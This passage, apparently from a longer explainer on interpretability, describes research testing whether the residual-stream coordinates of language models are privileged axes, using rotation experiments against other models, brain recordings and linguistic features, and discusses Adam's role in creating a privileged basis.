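One of the new circuits determines whether a string in computer code ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron responds to both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. If we scale the neurons' responses to equal size, a double mark gives (1, 1) and a single mark gives (1, -1). These two directions are orthogonal, but neither lies on a neuron's axis, because both neurons respond to both marks. If we instead choose "is a quotation mark" and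 "which kind" as the concepts, each has its own neuron.

Gao and colleagues had to train these models from scratch, and found that sparser weights made a model less capable for its size. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* concedes that neurons picked at random from the whole model are generally not nearly as interpretable as those in the circuits.

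## Rotating the neurons of twelve language models

In a transformer's MLP blocks, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to expect concepts to line up with neurons. No such function acts on the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token and every block adds to. In the November 2026 preprint *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested whether the residual stream's axes are special anyway. They rotated the residual streams of 12 language models and checked whether the rotated coordinates matched other models, human brain activity and linguistic features less well than the original coordinates did.

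### Why the axes were expected to be arbitrary

As in the layers discussed earlier, the weights can undo a rotation Q of the residual vector h. Each block reads h through a matrix A and adds its result to the stream through a matrix B. If we replace h with Qh, every A with AQᵀ and every B with QB, each block still receives Ah and adds a rotated version of its old result. The model's outputs stay the same, even though every coordinate of the residual stream has changed.

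Transformers also normalise h before each block reads it. This step divides h by a measure of its length, which a rotation preserves, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, which we can first merge into A. Some models also subtract the average of all the coordinates. This singles out the direction (1, 1, ..., 1), which is equally far from every axis and so doesn't favour any coordinate.

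Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis, so by their usage a residual stream might have no neurons. Here the word still means any single coordinate.

The argument shows that every rotated version of a trained model would work equally well, but not that training is equally likely to produce each of them.

### Matching one coordinate at a time

De Varda and colleagues adopted a method that Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had developed for vision and hearing in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. It compares a source, here a language model's residual stream, with a target, such as the residual stream of another model:

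1. Run the same sentences through both models and average each coordinate's activations over the tokens of each sentence.
2. On 60% of the sentences, find the source coordinate that correlates most strongly with each target coordinate, whether positively or negatively. Several target coordinates may share one source coordinate.
3. Calculate the correlation of each pair on sentences held back from the search, reversing its sign if the correlation in step 2 was negative.
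4. Average these correlations over all the target coordinates.

The two-neuron code for dogs and grass shows why the score depends on the axes. Suppose the target has one neuron for dogs and one for grass, and the two concepts vary independently and by equal amounts. If the source also has one neuron for each, the score is 1. If the source instead stores dogs along (0.8, 0.6) and grass along (-0.6, 0.8), its first neuron has a correlation of 0.8 with dogs, and its second has the same correlation with grass. The score falls to 0.8, although the source contains the same information and the distances between its activations are unchanged.

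De Varda and colleagues calculated the score for the model's own axes, for ten random rotations, and for the best rotation they could find. They also tried partial rotations, as in the 2017 test on AlexNet. Random rotations would make no difference on average if a model's axes were arbitrary, and no rotation could improve the score if the axes were perfectly aligned with the target.

### A small difference in every pair of models

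The 12 models have between 124 million and 3 billion parameters and come from six families. Nine are transformers, and three are versions of Mamba, which has a different architecture, a state-space model. De Varda and colleagues paired one transformer, Pythia-160M, with each of the other 11 models and with a second copy trained from a different random start. They used 627 sentences.

The average score was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027, and it was positive in all 12 pairs. The two copies of Pythia-160M matched best, at 0.30, but rotation reduced their score by about as much as it did for models from different families. Across four depths in the models, the difference ranged only from 0.020 to 0.022.

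The effect is consistent but small, since more than nine-tenths of the score remains after a random rotation. If the 768 coordinates of Pythia-160M's residual stream were uncorrelated and equally variable, and one of them matched a target coordinate perfectly, the best match after a random rotation would have a correlation of only about 0.12. A score of 0.25 after rotation therefore suggests that the activations vary much more along some directions than others, because almost any mixture of coordinates includes some of those directions. In the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, de Varda and colleagues found one direction to which every coordinate contributed with the same sign.

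The significance test gives a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest possible with 12 pairs. But all the pairs include Pythia-160M, so they aren't independent. The result would be more convincing if de Varda and colleagues had used several reference models.

### Brain responses

The second comparison used human brain activity as the target. Participants had read the same 627 sentences in two experiments while a scanner recorded the activity of voxels, small blocks of brain tissue that each contain many neurons. From the areas of each person's brain that respond to language, De Varda and colleagues kept the 20% of voxels that responded most consistently when the person reread a sentence.

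In the experiment with 384 sentences, a random rotation lowered the average correlation by about 17%, from 0.065 to 0.054. In the experiment with 243 sentences, it lowered the average by about 27%, from 0.071 to 0.052. In both experiments, all 12 models had a higher correlation on their original axes than on the rotated ones.

The correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even after the selection, two recordings of the same voxel had an average correlation of only 0.089 in one experiment and 0.131 in the other. Each person usually read each sentence about three times, and averaging the recordings removes some of the noise. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, a perfect prediction would have a correlation of about 0.5 with the averaged recordings. A single coordinate of a language model therefore predicts only a small part of what is predictable about a voxel.

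When de Varda and colleagues matched coordinates only by positive correlations, as Khosla and colleagues had, the advantage in the smaller experiment became marginal. They attribute this to the shared direction in the largest GPT-2 model. A rotation gives the mixed coordinates both positive and negative shares of that direction, so they can match voxels of either sign, while the original coordinates can't.

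### Linguistic features

Two models could share an axis that nobody can interpret, so De Varda and colleagues distinguish convergence, where the same axes recur in different systems, from content, where an axis matches a feature that people can name. To test for content, they matched axes with five kinds of linguistic feature.

Three were yes-or-no labels for whether a made-up word had the right ending, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a word belonged to a category. In the last, for example, "caterpillars, and other insects" is right and "caterpillars, and other gems" is wrong. The other two were people's ratings of 13,372 words, one for how strongly each word relates to each of six senses and the other for three aspects of emotion, such as pleasantness.

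| Feature | Advantage of the model's own axes over random ones | Models with an advantage (of 12) | Score after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of made-up words | 0.038 | 11 | 0.68 |
| Grammar (12 tests) | 0.018 | 12 | 0.78 |
| Word categories | 0.046 | 10 | 0.59 |
| Relation to the senses | 0.054 | 11 | 0.60 |
| Emotion | 0.032 | 9 | 0.60 |

Across the 12 grammar tests, the advantage ranged from 0.003 to 0.045 and was statistically significant in eight. It seemed larger for tests that involve the forms of words, such as irregular participles and agreement, than for tests that involve only sentence structure. A different choice of tests could therefore have made the average advantage on grammar two or three times as large, or almost zero.

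### What the best rotation measures

De Varda and colleagues searched for the best rotation by starting from the model's own axes and adjusting the rotation step by step to raise the score. On held-out data, the resulting rotation scored higher than the model's own axes for every model and every target. They therefore call the model's own axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random axes but well short of the best ones.

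De Varda and colleagues reported all three scores for brain responses in a version of the analysis that included every voxel in the language areas. The averages were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for the model's own axes and 0.057 for the best rotation in one experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. In both, the model's own axes scored about a third of the way from random to best. They describe the gap between the model's own axes and the best rotation as large for other models and for linguistic features.

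However, the best rotation has a big advantage because the search fits it to the target, which the model's training never involved. A rotation of 768 dimensions has almost 300,000 adjustable angles. With a single yes-or-no label, the search only has to point one axis in the direction that best predicts the label. That axis then acts as a linear probe, and the comparison shows that a combination of all the coordinates predicts the label better than one coordinate does. The result would differ only for a feature that a single neuron already predicts almost perfectly.

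In a second test, De Varda and colleagues looked for one rotation that would suit all the linguistic features together (14 labels and nine ratings). The average scores differed by at most 0.015 from those of rotations fitted to each feature set separately. Rotated axes are always at right angles to one another, so these features can be read along orthogonal axes with hardly any loss, though some related ratings might share an axis. A rotation can therefore give the features much better single neurons than training produced, as one would expect if training doesn't favour a single-neuron code for these particular features.

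A model's neurons can fall short of the best rotation for the tested concepts and still encode other concepts one per neuron. In the earlier code with one neuron for each pair of colour and shape, the neuron for red circles has a correlation of only 0.58 with "red" if red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares are equally common. Rotating the axes so that one of them adds the two red neurons together raises this to 1. The original neurons would therefore look far from optimal on the test that de Varda and colleagues used. If language models store features that are narrower than the ones linguists label, or different from them, their neurons would also fall short on this test.

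### Privileged and still polysemantic

Coordinates can match concepts better than random axes do even if each coordinate stores several concepts. Suppose a coordinate's activation is the sum of four unrelated features that are independent and have equal variance. Its correlation with each feature is 0.5. If the other 767 coordinates have the same variance as this one and are unrelated to the four features, then after a random rotation, each feature's highest correlation with any coordinate would be about 0.06. The original axis is clearly privileged, but the coordinate is polysemantic, and we couldn't tell from its activation alone which of the four features was present.

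De Varda and colleagues make the same distinction. They test whether a coordinate carries more information about a target than a random direction does. The extra information justifies looking at individual coordinates, because a method unaffected by rotation would miss it, but it doesn't justify treating a coordinate's best match as its meaning.

### Sparser readouts

De Varda and colleagues also tested whether a few coordinates are enough to read a feature. For each feature they trained a linear readout, which multiplies every coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. They then calculated the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In every model, the weights had higher kurtosis with the model's own axes than with randomly rotated ones, on both the yes-or-no labels and the ratings.

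A code can have high kurtosis and still be widely spread. Suppose that 760 of 768 weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the other eight have size 5. The kurtosis is then about 3, on a scale where a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0, but the eight large weights hold only about a fifth of the total squared weight. A better measure of concentration would be the number of coordinates the readout needs to reach, say, 90% of its full accuracy.

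Like any probe, these readouts don't show how the model's later layers read the feature. De Varda and colleagues didn't switch any coordinates off, so their results don't establish that the models use those coordinates. They suggest that sparse codes may reduce interference between features, but say they haven't tested this directly.

### An advantage that grows during training

If the architecture made the axes special, they should be special before training starts. De Varda and colleagues checked this in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 29 points during training, they compared two models of each size with different random starts.

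Before training, the models' own axes had an average advantage over random axes of 0.003, which isn't clearly different from zero. By the end of training, the advantage had grown in all five model sizes and averaged 0.014, so most of it is learned. The largest increase came late, after about 60 billion tokens of text. In the four larger sizes, the match between the two models' axes peaked early, then fell and only partly recovered, but the advantage kept growing slowly.

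One explanation is that hard tasks have few good solutions, so networks trained on them end up alike. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) develop this idea mathematically in *Contravariance Theory*. They note that the early layers of image networks, although far from the output, develop units that respond to stripes at a particular angle, as many neurons in the brain's first visual area do. According to de Varda and colleagues, the theory predicts that single units will match only where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which is true of the MLP neurons but not of the residual stream.

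### The role of Adam

The training algorithm is another possible cause. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. Adam, a widely used alternative, gives each weight its own step size by dividing the weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients.

On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (0.8, 0.6), gradient descent moves along that line, about 37 degrees from the first axis. Adam changes both weights by the same amount, so it moves at 45 degrees. If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes (1, 0), Adam moves along it. Adam's path therefore depends on which coordinates we use, unlike gradient descent's.

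Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces this to how Adam squares each gradient entry. Squaring the entries and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring, unless the rotation only reorders the coordinates or flips their signs. Only these rotations turn every neuron's axis into a neuron's axis, so Adam treats the neurons' axes differently from all other sets of axes.

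Singh tested the consequences inside attention heads, where only the product of the query and key weights affects the output. He trained two copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function, one with its queries and keys rotated. With gradient descent, or with a version of Adam that has one step size for all the weights, the copies continued to match. With ordinary Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. As a control, he made a tiny random change to one copy instead of rotating it. The rotation caused a gap about 10,000 times as large at the first step.

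For the residual stream, de Varda and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah and a 2024 forum post by Caples and Neuhaus, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*. An experiment in *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports the claim in that title. It used OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that rotates the gradient, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. In models trained this way, the kurtosis of the hidden activations was close to 3, the value for a normal distribution on the scale used there. The usual extreme activations had largely disappeared, and the models performed as well as before.

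That last finding seems to conflict with *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024), which found that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the weights. But it also found that some structured rotations did no harm or even helped, so the choice of rotation may explain the difference.

De Varda and colleagues suggest how Adam could produce their result. Adam also sets separate step sizes for the weights that carry each MLP neuron's output to the residual stream. If, after training, a coordinate of the stream gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons, it will respond to much the same things as they do. MLP neurons can be similar in different models, so the coordinates would be too. The coordinates probably resemble the neurons only weakly, since circuits made of MLP outputs had to be far larger than circuits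 made of MLP neurons, but this would fit the weak effect that de Varda and colleagues found.

None of these experiments connects Adam directly to the matching scores. OrthoAdam removes extreme activations, but a coordinate can match a linguistic feature without them. A direct test would train pairs of models, one with Adam and one with Singh's shared step size, and check whether the advantage of the models' own axes disappears with the shared step size.

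### Vision, hearing and language

The axes seem to matter more in vision and hearing. Khosla and colleagues rotated the activations of networks trained on natural images and sounds, as well as recordings from several brain systems. The original axes matched better than rotated ones between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. They also report that the original axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later areas, and that they improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. De Varda and colleagues, citing the full 2026 version, say the original axes in that work were much closer to the best rotation than those of language models are, but they give no figures.

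Khosla and Williams had earlier named the two possibilities the "convergent basis hypothesis" and the "arbitrary basis hypothesis". Their results on image networks supported the first, even when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16 or networks trained on different sets of photographs.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether such axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for differing from them. For every layer they tested, the first group classified more accurately, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues say this supports the idea that some axes work better once a nonlinear function acts on each neuron. But their measure of alignment also depends on the overall geometry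 of the activations. The second group may have done worse because it had to avoid a useful geometry, and the first group may have benefited from copying a trained network.

Architecture may not be the whole explanation for image networks either. Robinson (2025) found that whether specialised, brain-like neurons emerge depends on how a network is trained, not strictly on its architecture.

De Varda and colleagues suggest that language networks mix more because the same activations have to serve word forms, grammar, meaning and reasoning. They point out that the brain's language areas also handle grammar and word meaning together. A study of more than 14,000 neurons in the mouse cortex shows a similar gradient from specialised to mixed neurons, and since mice have no language, the gradient can't be specific to language. SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*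 reports that neurons with a clear speciality were common in the primary sensory regions, while neurons in regions further along responded to varied mixtures of sights, movements and decisions.

The difference between vision and language could come from the layers that de Varda and colleagues chose, a simpler explanation that their data can't exclude. Image networks usually apply a function such as ReLU to each neuron, but nothing like it acts on the coordinates of a residual stream. Running the same three-way comparison on the MLP neurons of the same 12 models would separate the two explanations. If language itself makes mixing more likely, those neurons should also fall well short of the best rotation.
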